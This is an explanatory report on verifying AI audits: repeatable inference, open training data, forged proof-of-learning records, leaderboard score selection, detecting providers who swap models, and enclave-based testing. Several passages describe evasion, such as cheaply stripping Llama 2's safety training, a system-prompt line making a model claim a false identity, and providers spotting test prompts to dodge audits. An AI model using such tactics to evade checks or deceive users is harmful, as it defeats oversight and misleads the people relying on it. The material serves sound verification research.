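Fixing the kernels is not enough. *Vosti* (2026) lists other things servers do to save time, such as cutting long prompts into chunks and reusing stored work from earlier requests, and argues that the results have to be the same across the whole system. Different types of chip may also add numbers in different orders, so the developer needs to record the hardware and software versions along with the score.

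The slowdown from repeatable inference hardly matters for an audit. If the 500 answers average 400 tokens each, a server producing 415 tokens per second finishes in about eight minutes. The slowdown is a serious problem for a company answering millions of customers, which is probably why, as *LLM-42* suggests, people use repeatable inference mostly for debugging and verification.

*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues that repeatability is the wrong goal, because variation is an essential part of how language models work and deterministic inference suppresses it. The argument has some force for safety tests. If a model gives a dangerous dose in one answer out of fifty, a single repeatable run will probably miss it, and if it does, so will every repeat. The hospital's nurses will use the model with its ordinary randomness. So the institute should ask each question many times to learn how the model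 behaves, and make one exactly repeatable run so that others can check its work.

### OLMo and Apertus

A few developers publish everything. The best known is Ai2, a non-profit research institute in Seattle whose models are called OLMo. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. For these models, Ai2 released the training data for each stage, the code that prepared the data and trained the models, intermediate checkpoints, training logs, the test suite, and a tool for finding test questions in training data. In November 2026 it added a set of five smaller models for research. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* reports 1,707 checkpoints across the five, most of them saved every 1,000 training steps.

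The Apertus models come from Swiss public institutions, chiefly the universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the national supercomputing centre. They released the first version in September 2025, in sizes of 8 and 70 billion parameters. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest version, which can also take in images and audio. The release includes the weights, checkpoints from each stage of training, the code, and a list of every training dataset with its version and licence. The developers say that they left out websites whose owners had asked crawlers to stay away, even if the request came after the crawl. Outsiders can look through the datasets to check this, whereas with most companies they would have to take it on trust.

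Outsiders have learned things from OLMo that a hospital would want to know. Ai2's *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026) summarises a study, led by Kaijie Mo of the University of Texas at Austin, of how the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 answers questions about medicines. Many drug names have an ending that indicates the type of drug, such as "-pril" or "-olol". Mo's team replaced the ending, the rest of the name or both with nonsense and checked how the answers changed. For 51–59% of the drugs, the model answered much as it did for an invented name, so it showed little sign of having learned about that particular drug. For another 12–18%, it seemed to rely on the ending. The team then searched the training data and found that the model relied more on the ending when a drug was rare in the data.

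Black-box access would have been enough to discover that the model was guessing, since the team could have swapped the names without seeing any training data. But the team needed the data to find out why, and knowing the reason helps the hospital predict that the model will also fail on other drugs that rarely appear in the training text.

One of the later stages of Olmo 3's training used pairs of answers, one marked as better than the other. Ai2 (2026) reports that this stage improved the model in general but also made it more likely to comply with harmful requests. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, traced part of the problem to pairs in which the "better" answer complied and the "worse" one discouraged the model from answering. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* describes an earlier experiment on OLMo 2, in which researchers removed the examples responsible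 for similar behavior and retrained the model. The retrained model complied with harmful requests much less often.

This approach doesn't always work. Rosser and Lee, writing on the forum LessWrong, tried it on several unwanted behaviors in a simplified version of Olmo 3's training. They scored the training examples by how much each seemed to contribute to a behavior, removed the highest-scoring ones and retrained. Most of the behaviors barely changed. The main exception was refusal, which is consistent with Goodfire's results, since those also concerned whether a model refuses. Having all the data lets an outsider test an explanation, but the explanation may turn out to be wrong.

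Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) found another kind of fault that training data can explain. Developers assemble the later stages of training from many separate datasets, and a model can pick up accidental patterns in them. For example, it can learn to reject true facts when a question comes in a particular format. If all 500 of the brochure's questions have the same format, the test could miss such a fault.

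### Checking the training run

Mo's and Goodfire's conclusions depend on the published data being the data that produced the weights. A dishonest developer could leave out a dataset, such as one containing the 500 test questions. An outsider who searched the published data would not find the questions, and the score would appear uncontaminated.

The surest check is to repeat the training, which is possible for small models. According to Ai2, pretraining the smallest Olmicro model, with 275 million parameters, takes about a day on one server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, while the largest, with 2.7 billion, takes about a week on 16 such servers. Repeating the training of Apertus is much harder. Xu and colleagues report a training speed of 5,474 tokens per second per chip. At that speed, a university with eight of the same chips would need almost three years to train the 8-billion-parameter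 model on the 4 trillion tokens that they added.

A cheaper way is to repeat only parts of the run. Ai2 describes how researchers at the South Korean university KAIST restarted training from public OLMo checkpoints and slipped in new facts to see how the model absorbed them. An auditor could do the same without inserting anything:

1. The developer commits to its checkpoints, its settings and the order of its data by logging their hashes.
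2. The auditor then picks some stretches between checkpoints at random.
3. For each stretch, she loads the first checkpoint, trains on the recorded data and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

She also has to check the very beginning, because a cheat could start from weights that had already learned the answers.

Suppose the run has 1,000 stretches and the developer faked 50 of them. If the auditor repeats 60 stretches, using 6% of the full run's computation, she has about a 95% chance of catching at least one fake (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). If the developer faked only one, her chance is 6%, and one stretch may be enough to train a model on 500 leaked questions.

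In 2021, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues introduced a method of this kind, called proof-of-learning, to let a developer prove that it had done the work of training a model, for instance in an ownership dispute. Their verifier repeated only the largest changes between checkpoints and, because of rounding, accepted results close to the recorded ones. They argued that forging a record would take at least as much work as training honestly.

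Attackers soon found ways to forge a training record with less computation. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, started with a finished model and invented a series of checkpoints leading up to it. They then altered the training data slightly so that each step appeared to follow from the last. Fang, Jia and colleagues, including some of the method's inventors, found further attacks in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2023). For example, a forger can place false checkpoints so close together that every gap falls within the permitted error. The compressed models in the previous section had the same weakness, because accepting near matches left room for tampering.

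*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) has the developer commit to a record of the training data and their order. The record can be checked because a model does unusually well on text it has just seen. If a checkpoint does no better on the data that supposedly came just before it than on other data, the record is suspect.

Others tried to get rid of the permitted error. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) reproduced training exactly across three types of Nvidia chip by computing with extra digits, rounding the results, and recording which way to round in close cases. Their largest model had only 117 million parameters. In 2025, *Verde*, a paper from the company Gensyn, presented a library that forces different chips to add numbers in the same order.

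Exact repetition also allows optimistic verification, in which everyone accepts the developer's claim unless somebody challenges it within a set time. Suppose training took 1,048,576 steps and the developer logged a hash of the model's state after each one. A challenger repeats the run and ends up with a different model. A referee then compares the two sides' hashes for the halfway point. If they match, the dispute lies in the second half of the run, and if not, in the first. After 20 such halvings, the referee has found one step where both sides start from the same state but end in different ones, and computes that step to see who is right. *Verde* narrows the dispute further, to a single operation within the step.

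The referee therefore does about a millionth of the work, but the challenger has to do all of it. If nobody can afford to repeat the run, a false claim will go unchallenged. These schemes usually require the developer to put down a deposit, which the challenger receives if she wins. The deposit gives her a reason to check only if she thinks cheating is likely enough to justify the cost of repeating the run.

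She also needs the training data, which most developers will not give her. Zero-knowledge proofs of training could in principle remove that need, but they take far more computation. The method takes much less computation for a test, because a challenger with the weights can repeat all 500 answers in minutes.

### Publishing only the best score

A developer's account of a run can be accurate and still mislead if nobody knows about the other runs. The best-documented dispute about this concerns Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Arena turns the votes into a score for each model, on a scale where a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time.

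Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies had tested many versions of a model privately and published only the best score. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. A company that can choose the best of 27 scores has an advantage over a university that tests one version. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with the companies concerned and had submitted its own models, as the paper acknowledges.

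To show the effect, the researchers entered the same Cohere model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models scored between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

Arena disputed much of this. It wrote that its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any company could submit as many versions as it liked, capacity permitting. The margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped, so Arena considered the difference ordinary noise. It estimated the gain from 50 private tests at about 11 points after 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes came in. It pointed out that the paper's much larger figure came from a simulation in which the researchers had chosen the spread of scores themselves.

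Arena has the better case on the size of the effect. The paper's numbers are inconsistent, with a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. But attributing the gap between the identical copies to noise doesn't answer the complaint, because a company exploits that noise when it publishes its best score. New votes do correct the inflated score over time.

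A second problem is that if the versions really differ, a company can pick the one that Arena's visitors like best, and that version will keep its lead however many people vote. This is harmless if customers get the same model. In April 2025, Arena said that Meta should have made clear that its Llama 4 entry was a version customised to please human voters (Willison, 2025). Arena then added the publicly released version as a separate entry.

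Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit private versions, perhaps to three at a time. Arena's rules of April 30, 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, are milder. They still let companies test several unreleased versions, see the results privately and withdraw a version early. If a company later releases a version it tested this way, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Tests of models that are already public cannot be stopped once they have begun. Outsiders still cannot count the unpublished tests.

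Because Arena has released some of its votes, outsiders can find other weaknesses. Researchers at MIT and IBM looked for the votes that most affected the ranking. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* reports that removing two of 57,477 votes was enough to change which model came first. The top two models were evidently so close that ranking one above the other meant very little.

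The hospital's developer could address hidden runs by logging a commitment to each test before starting it. Anyone could then see that there had been ten runs, even if the scores stayed private, and ask about the other nine. A developer could still run tests without logging them.

### The price of openness

Test questions become less useful once they are published online, because they can end up in the next model's training data by accident. This problem is known as benchmark contamination. Trask and colleagues cite Ruijie Xu and colleagues, who in 2024 found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of 31 models. They also cite Schaeffer and colleagues (2026), who found that contamination inflates scores more when the model is larger and when the contamination is heavier.

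A company can also train on questions similar to a test's without copying any. Singh and colleagues trained models on varying amounts of data from Chatbot Arena. A model trained without Arena data won 23.5% of its comparisons on ArenaHard, a set of 500 similar questions, while one whose training mix was 70% Arena data won 49.9%. Arena replied that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and is a weak guide to results on the live site. That is fair, but the experiment shows how much practice on similar questions can raise a score. Models trained on Arena data improved little on other tasks.

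If the training data are public, anyone can search them for the test questions, although a simple search will miss reworded copies. If the data are private, the institute has to keep writing new questions. It could publish 100 of its 500 questions as examples, keep the other 400 secret until it retires the test, and then release them.

A more serious drawback of releasing weights is that the developer can't take them back. A company that discovers a dangerous flaw in a model on its own servers can fix it quickly. If people have downloaded the model, the company can only ask them to update. The Apertus developers require users to accept an acceptable-use policy before downloading, which lets the developers send out updates later, but they can't delete anyone's copy.

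Users can also remove a model's safeguards. In 2023, Gade, Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training in a version of Meta's Llama 2 with less than $200 of further training, which left its general abilities largely intact. The filters a company runs on its own servers are even easier to avoid, since a user can run the weights without them.

One answer is to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of later training on the material. The protection is partial, because the models could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt.

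Defenders of open weights reply that secrecy also has drawbacks. When weights are public, a university or a foreign regulator can examine a model without asking permission, and the developer cannot cut off a critic's access. The studies of drug names and harmful requests were done by researchers outside Ai2. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued in 2024 that critics should measure how much risk a model's release adds beyond what people can already do with search engines and existing tools.

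The result of that comparison depends on the model. For the small Olmicro models, the additional danger is slight and the benefit to researchers is clear. For a model that could substantially help someone build a biological weapon, it is hard to see how the extra scrutiny could justify a release that nobody can reverse. The hospital's developer can publish its transcripts and test code in either case.

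## Checking that users get the audited model

An outsider with the model's weights and the test code can repeat the institute's test on her own copy. But the hospital's nurses send their questions to a provider, the company that runs the model and answers users' requests, and the provider may be running something else under the same name. The audit's result of 460 out of 500 would then apply to a model the nurses never use.

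The provider may be the developer or another company. When a model's weights are public, many companies compete to run it. Resellers called gateways offer models from several developers through one account.

### Honest and dishonest differences

Some differences are mistakes. *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, a post by the serving-software project vLLM, traces faults in the open-weight model Kimi K2 to outdated chat templates. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks. The bug stopped the service from picking the most likely next tokens, and some people who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the replies.

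Other providers swap models on purpose but mean no harm. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a busy provider that sends some requests to a less loaded version of the model. Providers can also profit from the same swap, since a smaller model or a compressed copy costs less to run and they can still charge the full price.

The worst cases seem to be among "shadow APIs", unofficial services that sell access to closed models in places where the developers don't. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) tested three of these services by trying to identify the models behind them from their answers. In 45.83% of the tests, the answers did not fit the advertised model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) reports that one service sold as GPT-5 gave answers that matched GLM-4-9B, a much smaller model.

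The reason for the swap matters when the hospital decides whom to blame, but a wrong dose harms the patient just as much if the swap was an accident.

### Comparing answers with a reference copy

The hospital can't rely on asking the model what it is. Cai and colleagues showed that a provider can defeat this check with one line in the system prompt, such as an instruction to claim to be Meta's Llama. Rerunning the 500 questions would not help much either, because chance variation on a test that size would be much larger than the small difference in scores that a substitution can produce. In their tests, a compressed copy of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 77.84% on a broad multiple-choice exam, against 78.17% for the original.

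Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, proposed comparing the wording of the answers instead of their correctness. The checker needs only black-box access to the service, plus a reference copy of the model that she trusts. She proceeds as follows:

1. She chooses 20 to 25 prompts and collects about ten answers to each from the reference copy and ten from the service, with the same settings.
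2. For each prompt, she lines up the answers in pairs and counts the positions at which both have the same character.
3. She averages these counts for pairs of reference answers (*A*), for pairs of service answers (*B*) and for mixed pairs with one answer from each (*C*), and computes *A* + *B* − 2*C*.

If the service runs the reference model, mixed pairs should agree about as often as the others. If all three averages are 12, the result is 12 + 12 − 24 = 0. If mixed pairs agree in only 9 places on average, the result is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. Statisticians call this quantity the maximum mean discrepancy.

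The discrepancy will rarely be exactly zero, so the checker has to know how large it can get by chance. She can pool all the answers, split them at random into two groups, compute the discrepancy between the groups, and repeat this a thousand times. If the original discrepancy is larger than 99% of those from the random splits, she concludes that the models differ, with a 1% risk of a false alarm.

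Gao and colleagues tried this on models that they had compressed or watermarked (given a hidden statistical pattern). With ten answers per prompt, the median chance of detecting a change was 77.4%. They always detected a swap to an unrelated model, and they detected swaps within the Llama family about three-quarters of the time.

In the summer of 2024 they tested 31 commercial services, from nine companies, that offered four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published. Perplexity's version of the smallest model differed from Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model, did. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies that passed every test. The code is public, so anyone concerned about that connection can repeat the work.

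The method is much weaker when a provider uses a substitute model for only some answers. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from a large Llama model with answers from a compressed copy. When a fifth of the answers came from the copy, the test flagged a substitution about 5% of the time, the same rate as for an honest provider. With smaller models, it detected compression less than 20% of the time even when every answer came from the compressed copy.

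Zhang and colleagues get better results on mixtures by asking for short random strings, such as a few digits. Language models are bad at producing random strings, and each is biased in its own way. The researchers simulated gateways that replaced 30% of one model's answers with another's, using 17 commercial models. With 80 requests, they detected the substitution 85% of the time on average, with false alarms in 1.7% of honest cases. The 85% average covers only the 218 of 272 model pairs that they could tell apart well enough to begin with. Many of the other 54 pairs were closely related models, which are also the most likely substitutes. When the researchers had samples from the substitute beforehand, they could also identify it and estimate its share of the traffic to within about 4 percentage points.

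### Recomputing individual answers

A checker who holds the weights can do better by working out what the model should have answered. A language model gives each possible next token a score. Serving software commonly adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, so anyone with the weights, the settings and the seed can compute which token the software should have picked.

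Karvonen and colleagues turn this into a check:

1. The provider answers a question using an agreed seed.
2. The checker feeds the question and the whole answer into her own copy. This is often three to five times faster than writing the answer, because the model can process all the tokens at once.
3. At each position, she takes the total for the token that her copy would have picked and subtracts the total for the token that the provider sent. If they are the same token, the gap is zero.
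4. She averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with honest runs.

Suppose her copy gives "mg" a total of 7.31 and "milligrams" 7.30, and the provider sent "milligrams". Rounding probably explains the gap of 0.01. If the provider had sent "grams", with a total of 3.10, the gap would be 4.21, which rounding is unlikely to explain.

In experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly when the provider was honest. About one answer's worth of text (300 tokens) was enough to distinguish a model compressed to 4 bits per weight from the original almost perfectly. Subtler cost-saving changes, such as compressing the model's working memory of the conversation, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

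Fixing the seed also makes cheating harder, because there is then almost always only one correct token. Without a fixed seed, a checker can only test whether the tokens are about as likely as they should be on average, and a provider can pass that test by adjusting the randomness of a worse model.

But the provider has to accept a seed and disclose how it picks tokens. If it won't, the checker can ask for answers with randomness switched off, which need no seed. This will catch honest mistakes, but a dishonest provider could use the right model for those requests and a cheaper one for all others.

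The provider can also send a compressed summary of the model's internal values with each answer. Karvonen and colleagues needed only two tokens to detect 4-bit compression of the model this way. A provider could fake the summary by running the audited model on a cheaper model's answer, but then it would save little or nothing.

### Records that the provider keeps

All of this requires a copy of the weights, which the hospital's developer won't share. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets customers check the provider's work while the provider keeps the weights.

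A model computes its answer in a series of layers, each of which passes its results to the next. Jin and colleagues divide the layers into blocks, which form a chain from the question to the answer. As the provider answers a question, it stores the values that pass between blocks and sends the customer hashes of them. The customer can later pick any block to check. A secure enclave on the provider's premises loads that block's weights and checks them against a hash published in advance. It then repeats the block's computation and compares the output with the stored values. The customer learns whether the block passed but learns nothing about the weights.

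If the published hashes match those in the manifest that the institute tested, the nurses' answers can be traced to the audited model. The overhead is moderate. For two language models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, answers took 4–15% longer, each request required about 1 to 4 megabytes of storage, and checking a block took 6 to 27 seconds.

The numbers have to be precise, however. In a common 16-bit format, harmless rounding errors were about as large as the changes an attacker would need to make to alter an answer. Jin and colleagues therefore recommend at least 32 bits for this purpose, which doubles the memory the weights take up. A provider that compresses models to save money is unlikely to do this voluntarily.

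### Moonshot's test of other hosts

Developers of open-weight models also want this checked, because users blame the model when a host runs it badly. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind Kimi K2, publishes a test for companies that host its models. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* describes the original version, which sends a fixed set of prompts to a host and compares the responses with those from Moonshot's own service. The test focuses on tool calls, which are requests the model sends to another program, for example to look up a patient's record. It checks whether the model makes these calls when it should and formats them correctly.

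Karvonen and colleagues report that some hosts' tool calls were only 61–72% similar to the reference. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sets a minimum of 73%. The results it lists are from November 2025 and cover a later model, K2 Thinking.

Moonshot has since expanded the test to six parts, including long mathematics problems that expose compression and memory bugs that short questions miss. The full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that many complaints about poor scores came from wrong sampling settings, but that differences between hosts and the official service were still widespread. Moonshot also gives hosts early access to new models so that they can fix faults before serving customers, and it promises a public leaderboard.

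This test is a good way to find broken software. It is less reliable for catching a host that cheats deliberately, because the host can look up the prompts. Moonshot also sells access to the same models, so it is judging its competitors. Hosts that dispute the results can run most of the test themselves, but Moonshot has not released the part on programming tasks.

### How many answers to check

Nobody needs to check every answer. Suppose a provider substitutes a share *f* of its responses, and a check on a substituted response catches it with probability *d*. A response picked at random then exposes the provider with probability *fd*, and all *n* checks miss with probability (1 − *fd*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one catch is

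1 − (1 − *fd*)ⁿ.

If the provider substitutes 5% of its responses and a check always detects a substituted response, 59 checks give the hospital a 95% chance of catching at least one, since 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05. If a check detects a substituted response only half the time, the hospital needs 119 checks for the same chance.

| Share substituted | Checks needed if *d* = 1 | Checks needed if *d* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
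| 20% | 14 | 29 |
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |

A 95% chance of detection takes about 3 divided by *fd* checks. This number does not depend on how many questions the hospital asks, so 59 checks work as well for a million answers as for ten thousand. The same formula gave the odds of catching a faked stretch of a training run, and it also works for the blocks in the system that Jin and colleagues describe.

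The formula holds only if honest answers never fail. If 1% of them do, 59 checks on an honest provider will produce at least one failure 45% of the time. The hospital should therefore check more answers and count the failures. It can expect four failures in 400 answers from an honest provider, and about 14 if the provider substitutes 5% of the answers and *d* is 0.5. If the hospital complains only when nine or more answers fail, it will wrongly accuse an honest provider about 2% of the time and catch the dishonest one about 93% of the time.

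Detecting a small share of substituted answers takes many more samples when no single answer is suspicious and the substitution only shifts an average. Halving the share halves the shift, and the checker then needs four times as many answers, because random noise in the average shrinks with the square root of their number. Zhang and colleagues prove that no test can avoid this increase when the two models are similar enough.

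### Providers that recognise a test

The formula also assumes that the provider treats checked and unchecked answers alike. Cai and colleagues describe how a provider could avoid detection by comparing incoming prompts with known test questions and sending any matches to the genuine model. It could also look for suspicious patterns, such as the same prompt ten times in a row, which the test by Gao and colleagues requires. Requests for random digits would also be suspicious if they came from a hospital ward.

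The best defence is to choose what to check after the provider has answered. The hospital can save its ordinary questions and the answers, draw 59 pairs at random at the end of the month, and have somebody who holds the weights recompute the answers. By then the provider cannot change what it sent. Jin and colleagues apply the same principle by requiring the provider to send its hashes before the customer picks a block. They also advise customers to delay checking where possible, so that the provider cannot learn their habits.

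Real questions contain patients' details, which the hospital may not be allowed to share. Staff could instead write realistic questions about invented patients and send them from the usual accounts, mixed in with the day's real questions.

A checker who can't recompute individual answers can use the method in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), which works with natural questions and sends each one to the service only once. She generates about 100 answers to the same question with a reference copy of the model, scores all the answers by how likely the reference model is to produce them, and notes where the service's answer ranks. Over many questions, the ranks should be spread evenly if the models are the same, so service answers that consistently rank near the bottom show that something has changed. She repeats questions only on her own machine, so repetition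 doesn't reveal the audit to the service. Karvonen and colleagues point out that the method does not reliably detect 8-bit compression.

### Silent updates

A provider can pass every check in March and change the model in April. The hospital can check for this without the weights, because Gao and colleagues' test can also compare a service with its own past answers. The hospital saves ten answers to each of 25 private prompts on the first day, then repeats the prompts every week and compares the answers. Zhang and colleagues mention a cheaper approach, by Chauvin and colleagues, that uses "border inputs", which are prompts on which the model is almost undecided between two tokens. Even a slight change to the model can change which token it picks.

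A detected change may have an innocent cause, such as the developer fixing a fault. The contract should therefore require the developer to add a new entry to the transparency log for every update. If the answers change without a new entry, the developer has breached the contract. If they change and there is a new entry, the hospital knows that the audit may be out of date.

A weekly test with a 1% false-alarm rate has about a 41% chance of producing at least one false alarm in a year. Repeating any failed test on fresh answers before complaining lowers that chance to about 0.5%.

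### Harmless differences

Repeating a test removes false alarms caused by chance, but not those caused by real, harmless differences. Different chips and software round numbers differently, and Cai and colleagues never got an exact match between a commercial service's answers and those from their own copy of the model in 100 questions, even with randomness switched off. Zhang and colleagues compared companies that hosted the same open-weight model and could tell 14 of 15 pairs apart. It is very unlikely that nearly all of these companies were cheating.

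Karvonen and colleagues handle this by running the correct model on several kinds of chip and with several setups, and treating the range of results as normal. A wide range makes small frauds harder to detect. With one of their three models, they could no longer detect a slight increase in randomness once they allowed for different chips, although other ways of combining the scores helped. The problem went away when the checker used the same hardware and software as the provider.

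Somebody also has to decide which changes are harmless. One widely used software library changed that model's answers about as much as compressing its working memory did, and the researchers left users to decide whether that was acceptable. The hospital can settle the question in its contract by specifying the precision of the weights, the serving software and the permitted settings. The checker can then calibrate against a definite standard, and the provider can't claim that compression is harmless.

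### Closed models

Most of these methods need a trusted copy of the model to compare with, and the public has no such copy of a closed model. If the hospital buys through a reseller, it can use the developer's own service as the reference, as *Real Money, Fake Models* did, but this doesn't check the developer's service.

While the institute has the hashed files during the audit, it could run a few hundred private prompts many times and save the answers as a reference. Months later, it could send the same prompts through the hospital's account and compare the answers using the two-sample test. The reference answers would come from the audited model itself, and the developer wouldn't have to release anything. The institute should use each prompt for only one later check, because the check reveals the prompt to the provider. The test would detect a wholesale swap, but probably not one that affects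 only a small share of answers.

Cai and colleagues conclude that no software method available to ordinary users can reliably detect a model swap by a provider determined to cheat. They recommend enclaves that attest which model is running, but the provider has to agree to use one.

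## Testing a secret model with secret questions in secure hardware

Enclaves can also help earlier, when the institute tests the model. Suppose the institute has written 500 new questions and wants to keep them out of the next model's training data. If it sends them through the developer's service, the developer's servers receive every question in readable form. The developer can promise not to keep them, but one forgotten log file could spoil the test. The institute could instead run the model on its own machines, but then the developer would have to hand over its expensive weights, which could then be copied.

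In practice, the evaluator is usually the one who gives up secrecy. Trask and colleagues know of no developer that has given an outside evaluator an unencrypted copy of a leading model's weights just to keep a benchmark secret. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that good outside testing needs privacy for both sides, and that current methods neglect the evaluator's privacy.

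Cryptographic methods let two parties compute on data that stays encrypted throughout, but Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, considers them far too slow for large language models. An enclave is much faster, though both sides must trust the hardware.

### An enclave test, step by step

The procedure below mostly follows the one that Trask and colleagues describe, with the institute and the developer from the hospital example:

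1. The two sides agree on what the test will compute, what result it will release and who will receive it. Each can give the other a mock version of its material, such as a toy model or five invented questions, so that their code fits together.
2. One of them rents a machine with an enclave and starts it. During start-up, the machine hashes each layer of software before running it.
3. Each side sends the enclave a nonce, which is a random number that it has never used before. The chip returns a signed report containing the hashes, the nonce and a public key that the enclave has just created.
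4. Each side checks that the signature traces back to the chip's maker, that the nonce is the one it sent, and that the hashes match the software it expects.
5. If everything matches, the developer encrypts its weights and the institute encrypts its questions so that only this enclave can decrypt them. Both upload their files.
6. Each side reviews the code that the other has added. The enclave runs nothing until both have approved.
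7. The enclave runs the test and sends out the agreed result, for example "451 of 500".
8. The enclave shuts down and destroys the key that encrypted its memory.

Whoever rents the machine can switch it off but gets no other special power. A developer that expected a bad score could stop the test halfway, so the two sides should log the start of every test as well as its result.

The start-up in step 2 works like a relay. The firmware loads a small starting program, which loads the operating system, which loads the test software. Each layer hashes the next one before handing over control, and the chip combines the hashes in a register:

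new value = *H*(old value, hash of the next layer),

where *H* is the hash function. The final value depends on every layer and on their order. If someone has tampered with the operating system, it can't hide the change, because the layer below hashed it before it ran. Software can add to the register but can't set it back.

The nonce prevents the machine's operator from sending an old report after changing the software. The fresh public key protects against an operator who shows the institute a genuine report from an enclave running the correct software but sends the questions to an ordinary computer outside it. That computer can't decrypt them, because the matching private key exists only inside the enclave that produced the report.

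### Reproducible builds and hidden code

A hash in a signed report doesn't show what the software does. If the developer says the program was compiled from some harmless source code, the institute normally can't confirm this by compiling the source itself. Compilers often include details such as the date or a folder name in their output, so compiling the same source twice can produce files with different hashes.

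A reproducible build removes those differences. The publisher specifies the exact version of the compiler and of every library, and replaces details such as dates with fixed values. The institute can then compile the source, or have someone it trusts do so, and should get the same hash, 7f3a. Trask and colleagues point out that a single honest person who gets a different hash and publishes it is enough to expose a swap.

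Fully reproducible builds are still unusual. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes a common substitute: a build service such as GitHub Actions compiles the program and signs a statement about which source it used. The institute then has to trust the build service. Nobody outside the chip companies can rebuild the lowest layers, because the code that controls the processor is secret. This secrecy is less of a risk than it may seem because every customer gets the same code and an operator can't prepare a special version for one victim.

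As with a manifest, the hashes must cover every setting that affects what the program does. Gloria Z thinks such gaps may be the most likely way for these systems to fail, because a cheat who finds one doesn't need to break any cryptography. Another weakness is that the report describes the software only at start-up, so if the operating system has a security hole, someone might alter the software afterward.

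The code review in step 6 could expose trade secrets, since both the program that runs the developer's model and the institute's grading program may contain them. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out sensitive passages if those passages use only functions from an agreed list. The list would contain basic operations, such as adding or multiplying blocks of numbers, that can't send data anywhere. The institute would then know that a hidden passage can't send the questions to the developer, even without knowing how the passage works.

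Limiting the output gives further protection. A score from 0 to 500 carries at most about 9 bits of information (log₂ 501 ≈ 8.97). A model with 8 billion parameters of 16 bits each contains 128 billion bits, so an institute that tried to steal the weights through the scores would need about 14 billion tests. If the enclave releases the full text of all 500 answers, the output could hide much more secret data, so the code review matters more.

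But somebody has to grade the answers. If only a score leaves the enclave, a program has to do the grading inside it, and no pharmacist can check whether an answer left out a warning. If the answers go to the institute, its staff can read them, but the developer still can't. A developer that thinks question 212 is unfair can't read it. The two sides could agree beforehand on a third person who may read disputed questions, but that person would be a gatekeeper, though with a limited role.

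### Experiments in 2024 and 2025

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried the procedure in 2024 with Anthropic and the British AI Security Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a test on Microsoft's cloud using an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100. Neither side risked any secrets, because the test used GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, instead of Anthropic's models, and five rows from a set of biology questions instead of the institute's tests.

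The aim was to find out whether two organisations could complete the approvals together. With everyone on the same call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files, running the model and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, or about 4%. Participants spent the rest writing, reviewing and approving the evaluation. Some found the technical detail excessive and wanted something as simple as the padlock in a web browser.

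In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) measured the computing cost. They ran a compressed version of Meta's Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters, stored in 4 bits each) in an enclave on Amazon's cloud and gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic requests. The model ran on an ordinary processor because Amazon's enclaves couldn't use a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that normally runs language models.

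| | Enclave, ordinary processor | No enclave, ordinary processor | No enclave, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as the same processor cores without one, mainly because the researchers had to rent a larger machine. It cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 compares the processor without the enclave to the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect an enclave with a GPU to reduce the overhead to as little as five times, but they didn't build one.

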